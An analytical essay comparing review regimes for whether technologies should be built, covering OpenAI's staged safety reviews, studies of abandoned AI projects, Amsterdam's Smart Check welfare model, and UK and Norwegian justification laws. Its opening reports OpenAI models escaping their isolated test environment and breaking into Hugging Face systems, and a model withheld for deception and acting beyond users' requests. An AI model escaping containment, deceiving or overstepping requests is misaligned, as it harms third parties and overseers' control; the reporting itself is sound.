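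By then the company had another reason to review models earlier. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review just before release would not have helped, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. In August the company was rewriting its framework, and its new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

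OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external use. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes these stages in detail. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave. Employees then use the model in their real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. The last stage is release to the public.

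At OpenAI, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each step. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may halt training or withhold the release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

OpenAI also proposes, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those engineers make for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and acknowledges that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI.

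On the day that document appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive by the company's standards and went beyond what users had asked for without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

This is good evidence that an internal review can block a release even when the company has something to lose. OpenAI held back a nearly finished product because of its behaviour, despite strong competitors and without waiting for a disaster or a regulator's order. But the refusal applied to one version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, and nothing in the stated grounds suggests that anyone had asked whether the world needed either model.

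### Safe enough and worth having

To apply a safety threshold, a reviewer estimates how much risk would remain after mitigation and compares it with a level that somebody has declared acceptable. To judge whether the system should exist, the reviewer also has to consider what it is for, who would gain from it, who would bear the harm, and what people would do without it.

A model can pass either test and fail the other. The benefits agency's model would easily pass OpenAI's test for catastrophic risk because it will never kill 50 people, but that result would not help anyone decide whether to use it to score 10,000 claimants. A model that might find cures for several diseases would fail OpenAI's test if it could also guide a novice through making a pathogen and nobody knew how to prevent that. A reviewer who weighed the cures against the danger might still refuse the model, but would have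 to consider what patients would lose.

Developers have good reasons to stick to the threshold. A general model has millions of uses, and no committee could add up their benefits before release, but experts can at least test whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Few people would want OpenAI's managers to decide which human activities deserve a better tool. The usual answer is that customers decide what is worth having by paying for it. That works well for a writing assistant but badly for a fraud score, because the claimants being scored are not the customers.

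How much risk is acceptable from a system depends partly on whether the system is worth having. People accept side effects from a cancer drug that they would never accept from a cough sweet, because the drug does more for them. The D.C. Circuit made the same point about power stations in 1971, when it wrote that pollution below the legal limit can still be too much if nobody needs the plant. OpenAI's framework bases its limit on the scale and probability of harm and the strength of the safeguards, with no separate step for benefits. But accepting any risk above zero still implies that models of this kind are worth some risk.

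When mitigation fails, a safety review can also become a decision about whether the system should exist. As long as another filter or another month of training might bring the risk down, the reviewer can postpone that decision. If nothing works, "not until it is safe" becomes "no" in practice, and the reviewer may come under pressure to move the threshold. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allowed for this by reserving OpenAI's right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. There is a case for that, since holding back one model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available, but it makes the acceptable level of risk depend partly on the least careful competitor.

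### A limit for a whole class of systems

To resolve that difficulty, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* had already called for "pacing the frontier" through joint action by AI companies and measures by governments. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the limits would rise as confidence in safety increased and people themselves became more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first check would concentrate on how well people can monitor a model.

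Nearly every other review looks at one system at a time, and a company that refuses its own model may lose ground to a competitor that does not. A shared limit would apply to every system above a certain level of ability, regardless of its developer or purpose, and would apply before the system existed. This makes it closer to the AI Act's bans than to a release review. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than give up human control.

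This raises the question of whether a whole class of systems should exist, but answers it only on grounds of safety. A developer with good enough safeguards could pass every limit in turn. Someone who objects to superintelligence for another reason, such as that it would leave most people without useful work or put too much power in a few companies' hands, would have no opportunity in the process to raise the objection. Altman and Brockman might reply that voters should settle such matters, as the Supreme Court told the opponents of the Utah railway. The companies would then be well placed to say when superintelligence was safe, but some government would still have to decide whether people wanted it.

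The proposal leaves the most important details open, including where the first limit lies and what counts as passing the check. It suggests measuring ability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to calculate and compare, but a model's usefulness and danger also depend on later training and the tools it can use. OpenAI would therefore combine it with other tests. An agreement among companies also doesn't bind anyone who stays out of it.

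### The reviews compared

The table describes the rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Review | Trigger | Question asked | Who decides | Can the answer be no? | Ground for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | A use on the banned list | Does this system or use fit the description? | Legislators wrote the list; national authorities enforce it | Yes | The use itself or, for some image generators, missing safeguards |
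| AI Act, conformity assessment (from December 2027 or August 2028) | High-risk system | Does it meet the technical and safety requirements? | Usually the provider; regulators can step in later | Yes | Failure to comply, or a risk the provider does not remove |
| AI Act, Article 27 (from December 2027) | High-risk system used by a public body and some others | Whose rights could it harm, and what are the safeguards? | The organisation using it | Not through the assessment itself | None specified |
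| GDPR, Articles 35 and 36 | Use of personal data likely to pose a high risk | Is it necessary and proportionate to its purpose? | The organisation; the data protection authority if high risk remains | Yes | Breach of data protection law, including a less intrusive alternative |
| Canada's directive | Federal system that makes or supports administrative decisions | How great is the impact, and which safeguards does it require? | The department; ministers at level IV | Yes, at the approval stage | Left open |
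| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis for a significant federal decision | Has the agency followed the minimum practices? | The agency, which can grant itself waivers | Yes | Failure to comply |
| City surveillance ordinances | A department wants to buy or use surveillance technology | In Oakland, do benefits outweigh costs, and is there a better alternative? | The elected council | Yes | The technology is not worth its costs, or an alternative is better |
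| Axon's ethics board, 2018–2022 | A product the company brought to it | Should Axon develop this? | The chief executive, after the board's advice | Only if the company agreed | Any |
| Google's list, 2018–2025 | A proposed AI application | Is it on the list, or likely to do overall harm? | Google | Yes, until Google removed the list | The purpose, or too little benefit for the risk |
| OpenAI's staged reviews | A frontier model moves to its next stage | Is the remaining risk acceptable? | OpenAI | Yes, as with GPT-6.1 Astra | Unsafe behaviour or inadequate safeguards |
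| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Any model that would pass an agreed level of ability | Are the safeguards adequate for this level? | Not settled | Yes, if companies adopt it | Inadequate safeguards |

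## Why AI projects are actually stopped

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of an internal safety review, but researchers who study cancelled AI projects have mostly found other causes, including poor data, lack of money, lawsuits and newspaper stories. The evidence is limited because organisations rarely announce that they have dropped an idea.

### Failures that made the news

Chappidi and Singh collected reasons for stopping AI projects from academic papers, journalism and industry reports, and sorted them into six categories: ethical concerns, feedback or resistance from people with a stake in the system, problems during development, the organisation's priorities and politics, lack of resources, and legal worries. They then looked for these reasons in two sets of real cases.

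The first set came from the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. In October 2025 it had 2,109 entries, 143 of which described the organisation's response with a word such as "termination" or "withdrawal". Chappidi and Singh excluded 52 of these, either because no AI system was involved or because the organisation had not really abandoned it. Of the remaining 91 systems, 77 (85%) ended after deployment, about 5% ended as proposals, and another 5% ended during a pilot.

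Ethical concerns contributed to ending 81 of the 91 projects. Critics raised bias or discrimination in 41 cases and privacy or security in 41, and some cases involved both. Lack of resources contributed to ending only four projects.

These proportions largely reflect how a system gets into the database. Somebody has to notice it and object, which usually happens once people are using it. If a company drops a planned hiring tool for lack of budget, journalists have nothing to report. Outsiders also have to guess why a system was stopped. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, worried about misinformation, but according to Chappidi and Singh, a university spokesperson publicly mentioned only the cost of maintaining it.

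### What practitioners remember

To find projects that never made the news, Chappidi and Singh surveyed people who commission, build or monitor AI systems. The 28 eligible respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been abandoned but were not. The table compares these 17 cases with the incident database. A case can count in several categories.

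| Factor | Incident cases, paper's text (of 91) | Incident cases, paper's summary table (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 48 | 45 | 8 |
| Legal concerns | 38 | 37 | 1 |
| Development problems | 26 | 23 | 14 |
| Lack of resources | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Organisational dynamics | 3 | 10 | 9 |

The paper's text and summary table give different totals for the incident cases, and the paper does not explain why. The difference matters most for organisational dynamics, where the count is either three or ten. Ethical concerns are the most common reason under both counts, followed by stakeholder feedback and legal concerns.

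Development problems were the main reason projects in the survey stopped. One team wanted to identify fishing vessels with a high risk of labour abuses, but had no reliable record of which vessels abuses had occurred on. It gave up while still defining the problem. Three other teams lacked reliable answers to train or test a model on, and two of them stopped only once they were working on the model. A member of one of these teams said the team eventually realised that a colleague's chosen method "was not scientifically rigorous".

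The survey has its own bias. Chappidi and Singh recruited volunteers through professional networks such as LinkedIn and Slack, and a sample of 28 people is too small to represent the industry. Several of their projects were internal tools that few people would have had an ethical reason to oppose, such as one that summarised notifications for software engineers. Respondents may also find it easier to say that the data was poor than that their employer was planning something wrong. Neither the database's figure of 89% nor the survey's 18% is therefore a reliable estimate of the share of abandoned projects that were stopped for ethical reasons.

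All three projects in the survey that involved ethical concerns were abandoned. In the five projects that continued against a respondent's judgment, the objections were about other things, such as whether the system would work. One respondent had warned a client that a tool for extracting details from leases might invent them, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Three cases are too few to show that organisations take ethical objections more seriously than technical ones.

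Most respondents reported no particular process for deciding whether to build a system. The Netherlands Court of Audit found something similar in a larger survey, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), which asked 70 Dutch government organisations about the 433 AI systems they were using or had used. For more than half of the systems, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks.

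### Campaigns against a system

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, examined 40 systems that critics wanted organisations to abandon. In 24 cases the critics had succeeded, at least somewhere. The study divides a typical campaign into six phases, which can repeat or overlap:

- **Discovery:** The public learns that a system exists or does harm. Pittsburgh had been experimenting with predictive policing for more than a year before a public report revealed it.
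- **Diagnosis:** Critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm for allocating home care would affect 1,200 patients.
- **Dissemination:** Critics publicise what they have found, often through the press.
- **Dialogue:** The critics and the organisation argue, in court or on social media. When a user reported harmful advice from a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, an executive accused her of lying and later retracted the accusation.
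- **Decision:** The organisation repairs the system, keeps it as it is or abandons it, or a court or legislature intervenes.
- **Death:** The organisation winds the system down, and people it harmed may seek redress.

Most of the organisations that abandoned a system chose to do so, often under pressure. Oregon's Department of Human Services had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted child maltreatment. It decided to drop the tool two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about it. Stopping a system through the courts took much longer. In Idaho, an algorithm cut disabled people's home care, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they secured a settlement.

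Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were stopped faster than systems that governments use on people, who may not know that an algorithm is involved. Systems that other procedures depended on were also harder to remove. After a court ruled against the algorithm Arkansas used to allocate home care, officials had to rush to train human assessors.

According to the study, publicity was a major reason projects were stopped, but this finding may partly reflect the study's method. The researchers selected cases with enough public documentation to reconstruct, which favours systems that journalists had covered. They also acknowledge that few organisations explained their decisions, and that shareholders or financial forecasts may have played a part.

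The Data Justice Lab, a research group at Cardiff University, had studied cancelled government projects two years earlier. It examined 61 of them in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe, according to Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022). In a summary reprinted by Whittaker and Taylor, the lab writes that systems had failed to meet their goals, caused serious harm, or provoked opposition from communities, journalists or litigants. Its account includes both poor performance and protest, as do Chappidi and Singh's two samples taken together.

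### Systems that come back

An organisation that stops using a system often can't stop anyone else from using it. Palo Alto, California, dropped its contract with PredPol, a company that predicted where crimes would occur, but public records showed that PredPol still had contracts with dozens of other American cities. After the Los Angeles police also stopped using its software, the company renamed itself Geolitica and replaced the slogan "The Predictive Policing Company" with "Data-Driven Community Policing". In 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property and was still maintaining versions of the algorithms when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

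They call this reincarnation. It also complicates their count of 24 abandoned systems, because they counted a product as abandoned if even one customer had dropped it. Chappidi and Singh were stricter and excluded many systems that had returned. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but later operated them in Pittsburgh. Malta halted a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it.

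Sellers have little reason to withdraw a product that one customer has rejected. Arkansas paid $460,000 to settle with three people whose home care its algorithm had cut, while the organisation that developed the algorithm paid nothing. Hundreds of others whose care had been cut received no compensation.

Whether a project returns may also depend on why it stopped. Respondents to Chappidi and Singh's survey said their organisations might revive abandoned projects if they had more time, more staff or better partners. In three cases, the organisation had found it cheaper or easier to pay someone else to build the system. A staff shortage is only a reason to wait, unlike the Participation Council's objection to Smart Check.

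### Inside Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check is unusually well documented. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated it with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, and published the findings in June 2025. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests on its own data and gave them the totals. The journalists had to trust the city to some extent, and the city could not exactly reproduce all of its earlier results.

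The city had hoped the model would prevent debt, since people who receive too much in benefits have to pay it back. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) stresses that the aim was not to catch as many fraudsters as possible. In its documents, the city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Its developers took many precautions. They chose a type of model that let staff trace predictions to particular facts about an applicant, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 variables, including a person's assets and number of addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. The city also assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights, and tested both its caseworkers and the model for bias.

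The developers also had to decide what fairness meant, which was difficult because two measures of it gave opposite results for the first model. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, so it placed a heavier burden on non-Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch, so by that measure it treated Dutch applicants worse.

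The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then adjusted the training data so that, for people with non-Western nationalities, applications with errors counted for less and applications without errors counted for more. It did the reverse for people with Western nationalities. This removed most of the gap between the two groups, but the model became less fair to full-time parents, whom it was already more likely to flag wrongly.

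None of this satisfied the Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients. City staff had presented the plan to its members in autumn 2021 and met them twice more without persuading them. The members called the model disproportionate and objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed. He thought there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system, and that its members feared another scandal. They had some reason to fear one, because the Dutch government had fallen in January 2021 over a childcare benefits scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

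In the 2023 pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications and was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations also rose, which the city did not want, and Lighthouse Reports attributes this to a threshold set too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but the new bias against women was harder to explain.

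The journalists' accounts differ on whether caseworkers also screened the applications that the model screened during the pilot. Pulitzer Center's article says a human reviewed each one alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening. If so, the city had no direct comparison, which might help explain why its own evaluation was more favourable.

The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The total was less than a quarter of one year's projected savings, so trying the model was a reasonable risk if the projection was sound. Elisabeth IJmker, the city council member who had complained of being merely informed, and some of her colleagues wondered what else the money could have bought, such as more staff to meet residents in person.

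In early November 2023, the city's adviser Hans de Zwart recommended ending Smart Check. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown the model was necessary or useful enough to justify that risk. The second argument concerned whether the system was warranted. When Rutger Groot Wassink stopped the pilot later that month, he cited only the risk of discrimination. He later told the city council that other parties would "have rightly criticized" him for defending a pilot with so much bias.

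In January 2024, two months after Groot Wassink's decision, the city council abolished the Participation Council. The city government's official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the participation system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. The city would consult organisations that represented benefit recipients until it had a new system. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, but his statement does not bind a future administration.

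### Would an earlier review have stopped them?

More specialist review would probably not have stopped Amsterdam's Smart Check sooner, since the specialists had approved it. If the Participation Council's advice had been binding, the project would have ended in March 2022, 20 months before it did. The city would have saved part of the cost and spared some people a needless investigation. But the city first tested the model for bias that May, so it might never have learned that its caseworkers were biased too.

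A body with the power to weigh the whole project might also have approved it. In 2022 the city could promise fewer investigations and large savings, and only the pilot showed that the model did not deliver them. A reviewer could have noticed that the training data did not match ordinary applications, but would probably have asked the developers to correct it. To refuse the project at that stage, the body would have had to accept the Participation Council's argument that even a successful model was not worth the intrusion.

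The survey offers somewhat better evidence for early checks. At least two teams carried on without reliable answers to train or test their models on, and a check at the start might have saved them months of work. It would have tested whether their projects were feasible, but not whether a working system was worth having.

In the incident database, 85% of abandoned systems ended after deployment, but this doesn't settle the matter, because some may have had no review and others may have passed one. The database also probably omits proposals that a review board rejected before anyone outside heard of them, so the cases in which review worked best are the most likely to be missing. Johnson and colleagues found that some organisations that announced their plans before deployment dropped them before anyone was harmed, but public opposition may have mattered more in those cases than formal review.

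A better test would compare similar organisations with and without a formal decision on whether to build, and follow every proposal from the start. Public records are a poor basis for such a study. The Netherlands has a national register of government algorithms, but the Netherlands Court of Audit found only 5% of the AI systems it had counted in that register.

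## Two regimes that ask whether a technology is justified

Few of the organisations in those studies had to decide formally whether a system was worth building, but two older fields of law require such a decision. In the United Kingdom, nobody may introduce a new use of radiation until a minister has found that its benefits outweigh its possible harm to health. In Norway, the government can refuse a genetically modified crop partly because it would be of little use to society. The British test has not yet stopped a nuclear reactor, but Norway has refused more modified organisms than it has approved.

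### Why radiation protection starts with justification

The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of experts, bases its advice on three principles: justification, optimisation and dose limits. Justification comes first, and requires any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation to do more good than harm. If a use is justified, optimisation requires the people responsible for it to keep doses as low as they reasonably can, given the costs and social effects. Dose limits then cap the amount any one person may receive. In the UK, the annual limit is 1 millisievert for members of the public, excluding medical and natural sources, and 20 millisieverts for people who work with radiation. The average resident receives about 2.6 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources.

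In the first half of the twentieth century, many shoe shops X-rayed customers' feet to check the fit. Better shielding would have reduced the dose, but customers could also have checked the fit without X-rays, by walking around the shop in their new shoes. Radiation protection is based on the assumption that even a very small dose may slightly raise the risk of cancer, so an exposure that benefits nobody is unacceptable, however small.

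The UK made this principle a legal requirement in *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004*. A practice is justified if its "individual or societal benefit" outweighs the health detriment it may cause. Nobody may carry out a practice in a new "class or type" until the responsible minister has found that class justified. A class is new if nobody in the UK was lawfully carrying out such a practice before 6 February 2018 and no minister has approved it. The decision covers a whole class, so the maker of a new CT scanner does not have to prove that medical imaging is worthwhile.

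Since 2018, the decision-maker must be functionally separate from anyone who promotes or uses the practice. The energy department approved the earlier reactors, but the environment secretary took over decisions on nuclear power in 2020.

Approval can be withdrawn. Under the 2004 regulations, the minister must consider reviewing a practice after learning of important new evidence about it or about another technique with the same objective. An X-ray test whose benefits justified the radiation dose in 2005 could lose its approval if someone developed an equally good test that used no radiation.

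### Approving a small reactor

In July 2024 the Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, applied for a justification decision on a small modular reactor designed by Rolls-Royce SMR. The company plans to build much of each plant off-site in standard modules. At 470 megawatts, the reactor is larger than many others called "small".

The environment department consulted the public from 6 October to 1 December 2025 and received 50 responses, 40 of them from individuals. According to the UK Government's decision document, *Regulatory Justification of the Rolls-Royce Small Modular Reactor*, officials asked whether the reactor belonged to a new class, whether the application defined that class suitably, and whether it contained enough information for an assessment. About 70% of respondents said yes to each of the last two questions.

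None of the questions was about whether the benefits outweighed the harm, although some people commented on health, cost and waste anyway. Officials had expected to hold a second consultation, on the proposed decision. The law did not require one, and they dropped it because they thought the evidence was so clear that consulting again would waste public money. The government therefore never formally asked the public whether the technology was justified, which is what the procedure is meant to determine.

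The environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, approved the reactor in March 2026. The table shows what she weighed and what she left to later decisions.

| Subject | What the minister weighed | What she left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | Lifetime emissions far below those of fossil fuels and similar to those of renewables | The effect of the small core on fuel efficiency |
| Energy and the economy | Reliable supply, jobs and the public money needed | The price of the electricity and whether any subsidy is good value |
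| Radiation | Expected doses to workers and the public, and protection against accidents | Final doses, once the design is complete |
| Waste | The types of waste and how their volumes compare with those of larger reactors | Exact quantities and their effect on an underground disposal site that does not exist yet |
| Environment | Likely effects on water, wildlife, noise and landscape | Effects at a particular site, including the choice of cooling system |
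| Security and weather | Theft, sabotage, weapons proliferation and flooding | Each site's security plan and flood defences |

The statutory test compares benefits only with harm to health, but the minister also considered other kinds of harm. She recognised some disadvantages, including that the reactor would probably produce more high-level waste per unit of energy than the UK's larger reactors. A large nuclear accident could cost tens of billions of pounds, but she concluded that the design and the regulators made one unlikely.

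The conclusion depends heavily on those later regulators. For example, the minister expected the public's exposure to stay below 0.3 millisieverts a year because other authorities would require it. Relying on them is sensible for an early decision, but it also makes the test easier to pass, because even modest benefits can outweigh a harm that other officials are expected to keep small.

The treatment of cost is harder to defend. Officials wrote that they could not yet determine the electricity's price, but concluded that the economic and social benefits would outweigh the public funding. When the House of Lords considered the decision on 7 July 2026, Lord Roborough asked how the price would compare with that of other sources. The minister replied that cost-effectiveness was "not determined through the process", according to Hansard's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR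 SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026).

Baroness Grender, who supported the decision, asked how the government would prevent its backing for the reactor from slowing the growth of renewables. Justification does not answer that question either, because a practice only has to be better than not having it, not the best way to spend the money. The minister compared nuclear power's emissions with those of other sources, but did not work out whether wind farms and batteries would achieve more for the same sum.

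No speaker in the Lords debate opposed the reactor. UK Parliament's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026) records that both Houses had finished considering them by 13 July. Their approval does not authorise construction, which still requires planning consent, environmental permits and a nuclear site licence.

The government already had plans for the reactor. It had awarded the project a grant of up to £210 million in 2021, and a state-owned company, Great British Energy – Nuclear, had chosen Rolls-Royce SMR as its preferred bidder. In November 2025, while the consultation was still open, the government announced that it expected the first reactors to go to Wylfa in north Wales. The environment secretary does not run the energy department, but a refusal would have upset her cabinet colleagues' plans. The case for low-carbon electricity is strong,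 and she may well have made the right decision, but the approval is little evidence of whether a minister in her position could have refused.

### The case for dropping the test

That same November, an independent taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton advised the prime minister to remove most of this procedure for reactors like Rolls-Royce's. Fingleton (2025) argues in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that justification can add as much as two years of work "without any apparent upside", because other regulators later examine the same issues in more detail.

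Each application costs the environment department about £750,000 and can cost the developer the same amount. The department also has an £8.7 million arrangement with eight consulting firms to help with such decisions. Fingleton found that the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which oversees safety, had advised the department to ask Rolls-Royce SMR for many details the company had already provided, or was about to provide, in another review. One developer had to describe how a plant would take in and heat cooling water, which is hard to do so early.

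Most countries with nuclear power, including the United States, Canada, France and Japan, have no separate justification process. If a design meets their safety and environmental standards, they treat it as justified. The UK decides reactor by reactor because in 2009 a minister thought four designs were probably too different to share a decision. The barrister Stephen Tromans has since advised that the law does not require this approach.

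Fingleton's Recommendation 35 would have Parliament deem a reactor justified once it had planning permission or a nuclear site licence, or had passed the second stage of the Generic Design Assessment, in which regulators study a design before anyone seeks to build it at a particular site. The environment secretary would also declare light water reactors, the most common kind, justified as a class.

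A minister deciding on the whole class would still judge whether such reactors do more good than harm, but only once. Under the deeming rule, a decision made for another purpose would replace that judgment. Government guidance, which Fingleton quotes, advises against treating environmental assessment and justification as interchangeable. They cover some of the same factors, but "for different purposes", and may give them different weights, so the result of one should not settle the other.

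Fingleton thought it implausible that a project with planning permission and a site licence could then fail the justification test. That prediction is probably correct, but a site licence shows that an operator can run a reactor safely, and a design assessment covers safety, security and the environment, so neither shows that the reactor is needed. Planning officials do consider need, but national policy largely settles the question by stating that the need for low-carbon energy is likely to outweigh any remaining harm in all but the most exceptional cases. A reactor could therefore pass every review that Fingleton proposed to rely on without anyone weighing its benefits afresh.

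Fingleton's taskforce did not weigh the benefits of nuclear power either, because it took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. The campaign group Stop Sizewell C had already objected to this approach. Its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) argues that the benefits are a matter of political opinion, and that one purpose of justification is to examine them. The group opposes a nuclear power station, so it has an interest in keeping an extra requirement, just as developers have an interest in removing one. Most respondents to the taskforce thought other rules already covered every aspect of health that justification protects. They may be right, but the main reason for a separate test is to examine the benefits.

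Fingleton argues more convincingly that ministers have already answered the question for light water reactors. By 2025 they had approved three designs, for much the same reasons each time, and the UK had been running a reactor of this kind, Sizewell B, since 1995. Ministers were unlikely to learn much from a fourth decision. Even the Office for Nuclear Regulation (2025) thought the process could be more efficient if officials changed how they apply the rules.

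The government chose the milder reform. In *Building our nuclear nation*, published on 13 March 2026, it agreed with the aim of Recommendation 35 but said there was a better way to achieve it. It planned to work with Great British Energy – Nuclear on a single application for all light water reactors, to be ready within six months. It would then simplify the process for other kinds of reactor, and would consider changing the law only if that did not work.

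This would keep the question of whether a technology is justified but apply it to a class of designs rather than to each design. The drawback is that designs within a class differ. The Rolls-Royce reactor's extra waste was a small disadvantage, but if a future light water reactor had a much larger one, officials might not have to weigh it against the benefits. Less familiar technologies would still need their own decisions. The UK Government's *Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation application register* (2013) lists an application to generate energy from nuclear fusion among its December 2025 additions.

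### A refusal in the register

Ministers have decided on four reactor designs under the 2004 regulations and approved all of them. They approved the AP1000 and the EPR (which is under construction at Hinkley Point) in 2010, a Hitachi-GE design in 2015 and the Rolls-Royce reactor in 2026. They had not yet decided on newcleo's application for a lead-cooled reactor when the company announced that it would scale back its British operations.

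Other uses of radiation have had more mixed results. The UK Government's *Justification Application Centre Register* (2014), updated to spring 2024, has 26 entries. Ministers found four practices justified and one not justified. They decided that seven others belonged to an existing class and needed no new approval, and that four did not belong to one. Applicants withdrew seven applications, and three had no decision.

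The one refusal concerned a gas meter proposed by Sentec, a company in Cambridge. It would measure the flow of gas with a small amount of americium-241, the radioactive material in many smoke detectors. The americium would electrically charge some of the gas, which the meter would detect further along the pipe. The meter would have no moving parts to wear out and might last 20 years. The market was large because energy companies were about to replace around 23 million gas meters with smart ones.

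The Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Justification Decision on an application for the use of an ionising source* (2013) explains why the energy secretary rejected the application. Estimated doses were within accepted levels in normal use, and close to them if the source broke down. But mercury in the gas supply might damage the material around the americium and cause a leak that nobody noticed for years. Sentec's evidence suggested that the risk was low, but the company had not tested the source under operating conditions, so the government's advisers could not be confident about the risk.

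The department was also strict about the benefits. Sentec had not quantified them and instead cited the government's own estimates for smart meters, which help customers see and reduce their gas use. Officials replied that these benefits came from a smart meter's communications, which would work just as well with another way of measuring gas. They would credit the radioactive source only with what it added, such as a cheaper or longer-lasting meter. Officials thought these additions probably had some value, but wanted better evidence of how much.

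This is a proper comparison with the no-build option, because households would have had smart meters either way. The Rolls-Royce reactor got easier treatment. The minister was right to count its electricity, since the reactor would generate it, but she did not subtract what other reactors or renewables could have supplied instead. She also accepted several uncertainties, including the exact volume of waste and the effects of an accident. One likely reason is that regulators will supervise a reactor for decades. Radioactive sources in people's homes are not subject to environmental regulation, so the decision on the gas meter was a much more important safeguard.

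The test has also had more effect than a single formal refusal suggests. Nobody may start a practice outside the existing classes without a full justification decision. In March 2010 officials told two companies that their plans to X-ray vehicles with people inside would need such a decision, and neither company appears in the register again. In 2025 the Home Office applied to scan lorry cabs at ports with the driver still in the seat. Some of the withdrawn applications may also have been headed for refusal, although applicants can withdraw for many other reasons.

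The test doesn't require the benefit to go to the people who receive the radiation. In January 2024 the Ministry of Justice approved the Home Office's plan to use X-rays to help assess disputed ages. A person who says she is 17 may gain nothing from the X-ray, and could lose the protection owed to a child. Because the regulations include the word "societal", ministers can weigh the public's interest in an accurate decision against the risk to her health.

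### Norway's wider grounds for refusal

Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993 names more of the values at stake. Its purpose is to ensure that people produce and use genetically modified organisms in an ethically justifiable and socially acceptable way, in line with sustainable development and without harm to health or the environment. When deciding whether to allow an organism's release, the authorities must consider the risks and give considerable weight to whether the release would benefit society and promote sustainable development.

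Scientists first assess the dangers to health and nature. The Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board, a government-appointed panel, can advise on the other criteria. The environment agency then makes a recommendation, and the government decides. Regulations under the Act break down the criteria into questions. For social benefit, for instance, officials consider whether there is a need or demand for the product, whether it would help solve a social problem, and whether another product would do so better. The questions on ethics include whether using the product would conflict with solidarity with vulnerable people.

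Officials can also consider effects outside Norway. The Board has objected to crops designed to survive glufosinate, a weedkiller whose use Norway largely forbids. Norwegians who eat the imported grain might be safe, but farm workers in another country would handle the chemical. American research ethics boards have to disregard many distant effects of this kind.

Norway is outside the European Union but takes part in its single market, so EU approvals of genetically modified organisms normally extend to Norway unless it objects. Norway negotiated the right to object on its own broader grounds. By June 2021 it had approved five of these organisms, all carnations, and refused 13 applications that the EU had approved.

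The carnations show that the social benefit required depends on the risk. Nobody needs a carnation in an unusual colour, but the small pleasure it gives was enough benefit because the flowers pose so little risk. Importers sell them cut, nobody eats them, and they are unlikely to spread.

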